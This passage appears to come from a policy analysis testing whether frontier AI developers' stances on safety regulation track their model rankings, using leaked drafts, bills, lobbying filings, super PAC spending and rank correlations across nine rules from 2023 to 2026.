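If so, they were not the interests that the theory of raising rivals' costs describes. A leader trying to burden its rivals would want auditors to be scarce and demanding, whereas cheap auditors save every developer money. The blocking clause is more self-serving. The company with the strongest model is usually the first to reach any level of danger that might justify an order, so an obstacle to such orders protects the leader most. But it protects the leader from the government and does not hold back rivals.

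Anthropic had a recent reason to fear the government, because federal officials had temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft showed that Anthropic was more worried about officials enforcing rules against it than about whether they could enforce rules against everyone. A court hearing is a reasonable protection against an official with a grudge, but it's harder to see why guarding against such an official would require having evaluators certify themselves or preventing Commerce from ever writing standards.

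Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. A leaked discussion draft is weaker evidence than a letter on a bill because it may include demands that its drafters expect to give up in negotiation. But Anthropic did not write this draft for the public, and a private draft may reveal more about a company's priorities than an essay.

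### The proposals of 30 November

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that he wanted the government to have authority to block training as well as releases, because only a law could make everyone comply. The June framework had covered blocking deployment but not training.

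The waiting period would not obviously favour Anthropic. The developer with the best model has the most to gain from using it for research immediately, so waiting would set the leader back at least as much as anyone else. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such a delay costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a signature on the accord, although a company can have several reasons for a delay.

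OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman argued that developers should follow the same limits on how far AI may exceed people, and that a laboratory should have to prove its safeguards before it passes each limit. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The proposal was a large change in principle, because in June OpenAI had wanted each developer to make its own release decisions. How much it changes in practice depends on who would judge the safeguards and what would happen to a developer that ignored that judgment.

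Shared limits are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's race model at intermediate levels of risk, but also with a simpler commercial motive. OpenAI had slipped to second place by mid-November, and a limit on capability stops the leading developer first. But outsiders cannot tell which company had the stronger unreleased model, so it is hard to say which one the first limit would have stopped.

Google and Microsoft made fewer testable statements. Google's Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Microsoft's Suleyman made his remark about regulation that week. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture.

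### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft in June. Its sponsors revised it for seven weeks, narrowing its preemption of state law, and introduced it on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

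By 4 December Trahan had revised the bill, and members of Congress had proposed two stricter ones. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, a considerable change from the FRONTIER Act of July.

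None of the eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and Cohere) has a known stance on any of the three bills, and none has published a letter of support or opposition or a list of amendments. This is unsurprising for the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, which were only days old, but the FRONTIER Act had been public for more than four months. *What They're Saying*, a press release that Lori Trahan's office issued within a week of the act's introduction, quotes about ten supporters from think tanks and advocacy groups but no AI developer. A sponsor would probably have quoted a developer that had publicly supported the bill, though a developer could have offered support later or in private.

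The developers' own proposals give some idea of where they might stand. The next table compares the text of each bill with those proposals, but a company may well take a different position once it has to write a letter about a bill.

| Bill | Strictest duty | Closest developer proposals | Proposals it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Anthropic's June framework; OpenAI's request for compulsory audits | OpenAI on blocking and preemption; Meta on outside control |
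| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan | OpenAI's June plan; Google's plan; Meta's plan |
| SAFE AI Act | Government can block models and limit the pace of progress | Amodei's proposals of 30 November, especially embedded evaluators | OpenAI's June plan; Meta's plan |

All three count as licensing rules because each would let the government block a release. OpenAI's blueprint explicitly excludes that power, and its proposal of 30 November does not clearly restore it. Anthropic has publicly asked for the power twice, but between those requests it circulated a draft that would have made the power hard to use. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress when Anthropic circulated the draft, so the company evidently wanted different terms. Still, the draft is not a recorded position on the bill, and counting it as opposition would be a guess.

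### Rank in June and in November

Of the four plans from the summer, Anthropic's was the strictest, measured by how much control the developer would give up, followed by OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's. The Epoch index for 30 June ranked OpenAI first, then Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.8, and it rises to 1 with the November ranking, in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Rank and stance match more closely here than in any of the other fights since 2023.

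With only four companies, the match could be due to chance. Of the 24 possible orders, one matches the November ranking perfectly, and four match the June ranking at least as well as the real one did, so chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. The June ranking is the fairer one to use because the companies wrote these plans in the summer. Adding Microsoft removes the pattern. It ranked last of the scored developers in mid-2025 and had asked for licences, the strictest rule. If Microsoft counts as fifth in rank and first in strictness, the correlation with the November ranking falls from 1 to 0. Its plan was three years old by then, which is a good reason to leave it out, but a result that depends on that choice is weak.

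The gaps in capability also look too small to explain the differences in policy. At the end of June, Google was only half a point ahead of Meta on the Epoch index, but Google wanted developers to answer to a new regulatory body before each release, while Meta wanted no review before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were even closer, and they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a model. By mid-October Meta was briefly ahead of OpenAI on the Intelligence Index, but it had not withdrawn Zuckerberg's objection to review.

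The November ranking fits the critics' theory a little better. Anthropic led and asked for authority to block training, OpenAI was second and wanted shared limits, and Google was third and endorsed a principle. Meta, well behind, had no comparable proposal that day. But Anthropic's best public model also led in mid-October, when the company's draft bill would have limited what the government could do. Anthropic's position changed between that draft and Amodei's November essay, about six weeks later, while it kept its lead. Public criticism and what Anthropic was learning from its unreleased models are more likely reasons for the change than its rank.

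## Lobbying and election money

Lobbying and election campaigns cost a developer far more than publishing a plan. Federal lobbying records show how much a company spent, but not whether it supported or opposed safety rules. Election spending usually shows which side the donor is on, but much of it comes from executives and investors rather than the companies themselves.

### What a lobbying report contains

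The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500. Someone counts as a lobbyist if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Large developers spend far more than these amounts, so the thresholds mostly exempt small companies.

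Each report names the client and gives the amount, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the general subjects, the specific issues and bills, the lobbyists, and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. It doesn't record whether the client supported or opposed a bill, or what changes it wanted.

Lobbying filings can name a bill without showing which side the company took. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2025 covered the president's AI Action Plan, export controls and the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. Anthropic had an obvious reason to support the act because it needs a great many chips. Nvidia, which sells chips around the world, had an obvious reason to oppose it, but an entry naming the act would look the same in its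 filing.

Later filings are no clearer about what the companies wanted. In early 2026 Anthropic listed "acceptable use policy," the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, while OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta's lobbyists worked on "AI transparency," child safety, privacy and energy that spring. They could have been supporting a transparency rule or opposing one.

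The dollar amounts are also hard to interpret, because companies don't have to divide them by issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* adds that some spending never appears in lobbying disclosures. TurbineOne, a defence company, gets advice on its AI message from a lobbying firm that isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

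Unlike the federal government, Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts make lobbyists record a position on each bill. Iowa's choices are for, against and undecided, while Colorado's include "monitoring," which reveals little. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills on catastrophic risk in Illinois in April 2026. Reports in the federal format could have named both bills without showing which one each company supported.

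Massachusetts lobbyists must report on the second half of 2026 by mid-January, and their reports should add information about lobbying on the Senate's evaluation proposal. But the proposal is part of a much larger economic package, so a company that reports supporting the package may want something else in it.

### Spending by quarter

The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. A tilde marks an estimate from an annual total or a growth rate, and a dash marks a missing figure. The 2025 figures come mainly from Axios reports, including *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures also draw on The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions,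 armies of lobbyists* (2026). The figure for Meta's latest quarter draws on Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 2.0 | 2.4 | ~2.4 | 2.69 | – |
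| OpenAI | 0.56 | ~0.6 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 | over 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.0 | ~0.8 | 1.6 | 1.97 | over 1.97 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.25 | over 1.9 |
| xAI (X only) | – | – | – | – | 0.19 | – | – |

The xAI row covers only X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025. SpaceX, which now owns both, also lobbies on rockets and satellites, so its total would be an even worse measure of AI lobbying. Google's row leaves out some other filers under its parent company, Alphabet. Munis includes them and puts Alphabet's total at $4.13 million for the first quarter of 2026. Tech Oversight's figure for Microsoft that quarter is also a little higher than the table's, at $2.6 million.

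The third-quarter figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are minimums. The Albanian news site 24 ore, in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), reports that each had its most expensive quarter ever and that together they spent nearly $6 million. If so, Anthropic spent at most about $2.9 million, or half of what Meta spent.

The watchdog group POGO reports a higher total for the same three companies, about $7.5 million (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026)). It also reports a 23% rise from the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, compared with $4.42 million in the table. Spending rose in both sets of figures, but POGO's may be higher because it added outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which already include those firms' fees.

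### Size against rank

From January 2025 to June 2026, Meta spent about $39 million on federal lobbying, more than three times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Its best model ranked sixth in mid-2025 and fourth a year later.

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent the most on lobbying, followed by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Epoch capability index for 30 June ranked these four in the reverse order, with OpenAI first and Meta last, which gives a rank correlation of −1. This does not establish that weak models make companies lobby, because chance alone would produce an exact reversal among four companies one time in 24, and adding xAI, which is last on both lists, brings the correlation to 0.

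The simpler explanation is that the large companies have more business for Washington to regulate. Meta was fighting a federal antitrust case in early 2025, when it spent $8 million on lobbying. Microsoft's lobbyists work on tax, trade and software patents as well as AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet employed 88 lobbyists and Meta 86, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Size is only a rough guide to lobbying spending, however. Google and Microsoft both have more revenue than Meta but spend less on lobbying, apparently because Meta has more disputes in Washington.

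Anthropic's increase also has a particular cause, which is that officials threatened its business. Its spending more than quadrupled from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, a period that ended with the Pentagon dispute. It rose again in the spring, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, although it was slightly behind on the index at the end of June. A company can lobby hard against such threats whatever it thinks of safety rules.

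### The two election networks

Most AI election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. American companies can give to them directly, but foreign companies such as Mistral and Cohere can't.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

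Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but Earle reports that Public First Action passed $3 million to a committee supporting a candidate for Congress. Both reports can be right if the $3 million came from other donors, or if the condition covered only one of the gifts. The condition may not change much in practice, because a gift that pays for staff and issue advertising leaves more of other donors' money for campaigns. But it does mean that the $40 million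 shouldn't be counted as Anthropic's spending on candidates.

The other side's money can be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

The clearest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million.

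Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future stopped a legislator who wrote a safety law without replacing him with an opponent of such laws. Salop and colleagues' auction model, in which the higher bidder gets the policy it wants, doesn't describe this race well, since the side that spent more lost. But Bores's defeat may still worry other legislators who might sponsor an AI bill. That would benefit Leading the Future even if Lasher votes as Bores would have.

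Both sides had money in the New York primary, and the two companies most closely connected with that money, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the two highest-ranked models. The primary is a counterexample to a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action. He told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

### The general election

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

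Its most expensive competitive race was in South Carolina, where affiliated committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races also lost. In October, before the vote, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

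These losses are poor evidence of what voters think about safety rules. Both networks backed Republicans who lost, but many voters were angry about data centres, and many other factors affect a Senate race. Win rates would be just as hard to interpret, because a committee that gives mostly to likely winners can claim success without having changed a result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI committees. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

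The spending shows where each network was willing to take a risk. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge cites campaign finance experts who thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### Meta's own committees

Meta set up its own committees and in 2025 pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One (2025). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports, citing *The New York Times*, that the company set aside $65 million to elect state officials who are friendly to AI, though the amount it finally spends could differ. The $79 million for congressional seats does not include this money.

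The choice of state races is informative because states have passed the only American laws that impose safety duties specific to frontier models, and state legislators decide whether to add more. But "friendly to AI" could also mean favourable to data centres, or opposed to rules on children's use of social media, which Meta has other reasons to resist. The $65 million shows that Meta cares who writes state technology law, but without the candidates' records on a particular safety bill, it only suggests which laws Meta wants.

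| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known money | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, with limits on election use | Meta, $65 million allocated |
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards | State officials friendly to AI |
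| Bores | Spent over $8.1 million against him | Spent about $13–15 million for him | – |

### When a donation is the company's stance

Meta and Anthropic donated as companies, so their donations count as company acts. Brockman's donations are harder to classify. He is OpenAI's president, but he and his wife gave the money, and he doesn't control the company.

OpenAI's record only partly matches Brockman's donations. Like Leading the Future, the company wanted a federal law that would override state laws on frontier safety. However, in May 2026 it endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois, and its federal plan of 2 June treated New York's law as part of the foundation for a national one. That same month, the network Brockman helped fund was trying to keep that law's sponsor out of Congress. Treating the donations as OpenAI's stance would therefore suggest that the company opposes state safety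 laws, but its letters and plans show something closer to support for mild ones.

Research on other companies gives some reason to consider a developer's political spending separately from its public positions. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S*, used language models to find 9,917 public positions that 836 large American companies took between 2008 and 2025. Only 6% came from the chief executive personally. Companies that lobbied more also gave more to campaigns, but neither kind of spending was closely related to taking public positions.

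The comparison has limits because the researchers studied issues such as climate change, abortion and guns. AI rules affect a developer's main product, so its positions and spending should be more closely connected. Conway and colleagues also found that a company took more liberal positions when more of its leaders were Democrats. Executives' politics can therefore help predict what a company will do, even when they donate personally rather than through the company.

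It is reasonable to treat an executive's donation as the company's stance if the company endorses it or the executive controls the company, as Zuckerberg controls Meta. Otherwise, the donation is better attributed to the executive and is weaker evidence of the company's stance. The donation's purpose matters too, because some donations could have almost any motive. For example, the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

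By this standard, the New York primary set OpenAI's president and several investors against a network that Anthropic and its chief executive support, rather than OpenAI directly against Anthropic. This is still hard to reconcile with the idea that developers near the top of the ranking want the same rules, since the two companies were almost level that month.

Anthropic's $40 million is about six times what it spent on federal lobbying in the eighteen months to June 2026, so the company evidently cares about the outcome, but its reasons are less clear. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Spending $40 million for that benefit would be a bad investment if it produced an audit rule like the one in Illinois, because an annual audit would barely affect Google or Meta. It could be cheap if Anthropic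 expected a licensing office to delay a rival's best model for several months. The company might also want a reputation as the careful developer before it sells shares to the public, or its leaders may believe what they say about the danger.

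## What the cases show when pooled

Letters, filings and signatures are easier to score than election spending. Across nine rules from 2023 to 2026, they show whether developers with better models were more supportive than developers with weaker ones.

### Scoring the positions

A developer scores +1 if it asked for a rule or endorsed its final version. It scores −1 if it opposed the rule or wanted changes that would have removed the main duty, and 0 if it was neutral, sent mixed signals or accepted only part of the rule. If a developer said nothing, or only its trade association spoke, the cell is empty. An executive's statement counts as the company's if the executive controls the company, so Musk's support for SB 1047 counts as xAI's.

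The ranks come from a list that Epoch AI re-estimated in September 2026, and some differ from those in its older lists. Google's PaLM 2 scores 114.7 on the new list, which places Google third in June 2023, well behind OpenAI at 126.2. Anthropic's score for June 2023 is for a model from July, and xAI's score for August 2024 is for a model from December.

In the table, each developer's rank on the date is in brackets, and an asterisk marks a score that another careful reader might change. For the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, +1 means the developer wanted to keep the state laws.

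| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing, June 2023 | +1 (1) | 0* (2) | −1 (3) | – | – | +1 (no rank) | – |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, October 2023 | −1 (1) | – | −1 (3) | −1 (4) | – | 0* (6) | −1 (5) |
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | −1 (3) | 0* (2) | −1 (6) | −1* (4) | +1* (1) | −1 (7) | – |
| Keeping state laws, June 2025 | −1* (1) | +1 (3) | −1 (2) | −1 (6) | – | 0* (7) | – |
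| EU code of practice, 1 August 2025 | +1 (1) | +1 (4) | +1 (3) | −1 (6) | 0 (2) | +1 (7) | +1 (5) |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 0* (1) | +1 (4) | – | 0* (6) | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, May 2026 | +1 (1) | +1 (2) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Federal power to block a release, June 2026 | −1 (2) | +1* (1) | 0* (3) | −1 (4) | – | – | – |
| Massachusetts evaluations, August 2026 | −1 (2) | +1 (1) | −1 (3) | – | – | – | – |

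Cohere has no column because the index doesn't rank it and its only scored position is its signature on the European code. The White House accord is missing because every developer at the ceremony signed it, which leaves no differences to compare.

The pooled cases exclude New York's RAISE Act for lack of evidence. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most of the recorded opposition came from trade associations, but Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, also criticised the bill (*AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 that September, so it too may have had a limit on how strict a rule it would accept.

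Published trackers disagree about several of the starred scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records no public stance by OpenAI on SB 53, while CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the company among the bill's opponents. The institute describes Anthropic's final view of SB 1047 as cautious support, but *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* calls it neutral and argues that many people read too much support into Anthropic's letter. Anthropic didn't ask the governor to sign the bill, so it scores 0.

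Meta has two doubtful scores. It formally registered only "Concerns" about SB 1047, although it attacked the bill in its letters. After the legislature passed SB 53, Meta called it a step in the right direction but said it could be better, which is closer to a mixed position than to silence.

### Correlating rank with stance

Kendall's tau-b measures how often the higher-ranked developer in a pair is also the more supportive one, on a scale from 1 (always) to −1 (never), with an adjustment for ties. When no two developers share a rank, the formula is

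τ = (C − D) ÷ √(N × (N − T)),

where N is the number of pairs, T is the number of pairs with equal stances, C is the number in which the higher-ranked developer is more supportive, and D is the number in which it is less supportive.

The European code is a good worked example because it is hard to dispute who signed it. In rank order on 1 August 2025, the developers were OpenAI (+1), xAI (0), Google (+1), Anthropic (+1), Mistral (+1), Meta (−1) and Microsoft (+1). Seven developers make 21 pairs. The five full signatories tie with one another in 10 of these, which leaves 11 pairs with different scores.

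- **Six pairs fit the critics' theory.** OpenAI ranked above xAI and Meta and was more supportive than both. xAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral each ranked above Meta and were more supportive.
- **Five pairs contradict it.** xAI ranked above Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft but accepted less of the code than they did. Meta ranked above Microsoft and refused to sign.

The correlation is (6 − 5) ÷ √(21 × 11), or 0.07, which is close to zero. The next table gives the result for each rule and how it changes under one other defensible choice.

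| Rule | Strictest duty | Developers | Tau-b | With another choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing | Licensing | 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 if Microsoft is added in last place |
| EU duties | Evaluation | 5 | −0.63 | No value if Microsoft also scores −1 |
| SB 1047 | Evaluation | 6 | 0.77 | −0.12 with Arena's ranking |
| Keeping state laws | – | 5 | −0.36 | 0 if Microsoft scores −1 |
| EU code | Evaluation | 7 | 0.07 | 0.33 with the ranks of 30 June |
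| SB 53 | Transparency | 3 | 0 | −0.33 if OpenAI scores −1 |
| SB 315 | Evaluation | 2 | No value | 0.82 if Google and Meta score −1 through their associations |
| Power to block | Licensing | 4 | 0.55 | 0.18 if OpenAI was first |
| Massachusetts | Evaluation | 3 | 0.82 | 0 if OpenAI was first |

The eight values in the main column average 0.28, a weak correlation in the direction the critics predict. Choosing in the critics' favor on every rule raises the average to 0.54, and choosing against them on every rule lowers it to −0.13.

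The result for SB 1047 depends heavily on the choice of ranking. Epoch AI's older list ranks Google first that month and gives a value of 0.43. The new list ranks Google sixth, because it dates the company's stronger Gemini model to 24 September, after the legislature had voted. The new order fits the critics' theory perfectly, with xAI and Anthropic in the top two places and the four opponents below them. But xAI is first only because of a score from December, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are within about one point of each other.

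### How little one rule can prove

In small groups, stance often matches rank by chance. If three of six developers support a bill, there are 20 possible sets of three, so the supporters will be exactly the top three one time in 20 even if rank has no effect. If only one of three supports it, as in Massachusetts, the supporter will be the leader one time in three. The perfect order on licensing in 2023 would arise by chance one time in six.

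The SB 1047 pattern is rarer, at one time in 30. Multiplying these last three chances together, to get one in 540, would be a mistake because it counts only the rules that fit. It also treats the rules as independent experiments, though the same few companies appear in each.

Pooling every pair of ranked developers that took different positions on the same rule gives 43 comparisons. The higher-ranked developer was more supportive in 27 of them and less supportive in 16. This lean comes from the repeated appearance of Anthropic, which is in 20 of the 43 comparisons. The higher-ranked developer was more supportive in 16 of those 20, but in only 11 of the other 23.

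The weak overall correlation comes entirely from Anthropic, which has usually supported safety rules and ranked near the top. Excluding Anthropic removes much of the evidence about leaders, but OpenAI has led more often, and its positions don't show the pattern. The most useful evidence is therefore what each company did when its own rank changed.

### What each developer did when its rank changed

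OpenAI's stance varied even while its rank stayed the same. It ranked first when it took six of its nine scored positions, and in those six it supported a rule three times, opposed one twice and was neutral once. Anthropic passed it by less than a point in June 2026, and OpenAI then resisted both a federal power to block releases and the Massachusetts evaluations. That fits the critics' theory, but these were also two of the strictest rules on the list, which may explain the resistance. OpenAI was still second in August, when it asked California for a stronger law.

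Anthropic's record is the best evidence for the critics. In September 2025, when it ranked fourth in capability, it mostly opposed rules that went beyond transparency, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*. It took first place on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and the next day it published a plan that included ways to block a dangerous model. By July, its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, was describing transparency and self-reporting as measures that "we don't believe are sufficient anymore" (quoted in Terms.Law, 2026).

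The timing is less neat on a closer look. Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, when it was about a point behind OpenAI, and endorsed the Illinois audits in May, when it was about four points behind. It had asked for compulsory outside testing in 2023, when it was even further behind. Its view of the danger may have changed for reasons unrelated to its rank. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of unknown software flaws in every major operating system and browser.

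Anthropic's leaked October draft bill points the other way, since the company was leading when it proposed tight limits on the government's power to block a model. Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates such a text as a starting point must be fairly comfortable with it.

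Anthropic's promises about its own conduct became weaker over the same period. In February 2026 it replaced binding commitments to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. A company that believed in Fudenberg and Koh's race model might do this, because restraint is safer for a leader when a law also binds its rivals. A company that had grown tired of restraining itself and wanted its rivals to share the burden might also do this.

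In August 2024 Meta was close to the front, with its best model one point behind Anthropic's, and it fought SB 1047. A year later it was 17 points behind the leader, and it refused to sign the European code but was fairly positive about SB 53. By August 2026 it had narrowed the gap to about seven points, and Zuckerberg rejected any review before release. Meta's mildest statement about a safety rule came when it was furthest behind, which is the opposite of what the critics' theory predicts.

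Google's position in the capability race has changed more than any other established company's, with little effect on its stance. It was more than 11 points behind OpenAI in June 2023 and less than two points behind in June 2025. It then led the index for about three weeks, from 18 November 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. Google has supported only one of the nine rules, the European code, and it complained about the code when signing it.

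xAI entered late and has said little. Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024. xAI has since risen as high as second, but the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from it on SB 53, the RAISE Act, preemption or SB 315. Its rise brought no new requests for rules.

In short, only Anthropic became clearly more supportive as it moved up, and it began to do so before it took the lead.

### Other predictors

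The same 43 comparisons can test other explanations. Each row of the next table names the kind of developer that should be more supportive of safety rules. "No prediction" means both developers in a pair were of the same kind.

| More supportive if the developer | Right | Wrong | No prediction | Right and wrong without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks higher | 27 | 16 | 0 | 11 and 12 |
| Has a founding safety mission (Anthropic only) | 18 | 2 | 23 | – |
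| Has a founding safety mission (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 16 | 5 | 22 | 3 and 4 |
| Has no large business besides AI | 19 | 6 | 18 | 7 and 6 |
| Is not known for open-weight models | 12 | 1 | 30 | 8 and 1 |

**A safety mission** appears to be an excellent predictor only if Anthropic is counted as the sole developer that has one. OpenAI's founders also said they wanted to make AI safe, and a mission predicts OpenAI's positions no better than chance. The first of the two mission rows therefore shows that Anthropic behaves differently from the others, whether from conviction or for the sake of its reputation.

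**Income from other businesses** separates Google, Meta and Microsoft from the specialist developers. It could matter because a large company has more products for a new regulator to interfere with. But once Anthropic is removed, this predictor also does little better than chance.

Predictions based on **open weights** are wrong only once, when Mistral signed more of the European code than xAI did. The row counts Mistral as an open developer throughout, and Meta until 2026, when it stopped releasing the weights of its best models. Almost all the correct predictions involve Meta, so this result depends on one company nearly as much as the Anthropic result does. Meta continued to oppose safety rules after that change, which suggests that openness was not its only reason.

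**Exposure to the rule** is harder to count, because a rule usually covered most of the developers that took a position on it. They differ in how much each would have to change. Seven experts graded companies' safety frameworks for the Future of Life Institute in mid-2026, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The companies' best models ranked in the same order on the Epoch index after 9 June.

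The match makes the effects of rank and compliance cost very hard to separate in 2026, since the leaders may support rules because they can meet them cheaply. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter rules and one member of its panel runs Encode, which sponsored both California bills. Still, the order of its grades is plausible.

In July 2025 xAI rose to second place without a strong safety record, so high rank no longer went with strong safety practice. Neither its rank nor its safety record would have predicted that it would sign only the safety chapter of the European code.

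**Relations with the government** may explain the timing of OpenAI's retreat from licensing, but not its earlier opposition to SB 1047 or Anthropic's defence of state laws. Anthropic's stance on regulation could itself have damaged its relations with officials.

### Strict rules and mild ones

Rank predicts a developer's stance best on licensing rules. The two licensing rows in the tables average 0.77, compared with 0.26 for the four evaluation rules that have a value and 0 for SB 53, the only transparency rule. This fits the auction model of lobbying, because a licensing rule can shut a rival out altogether.

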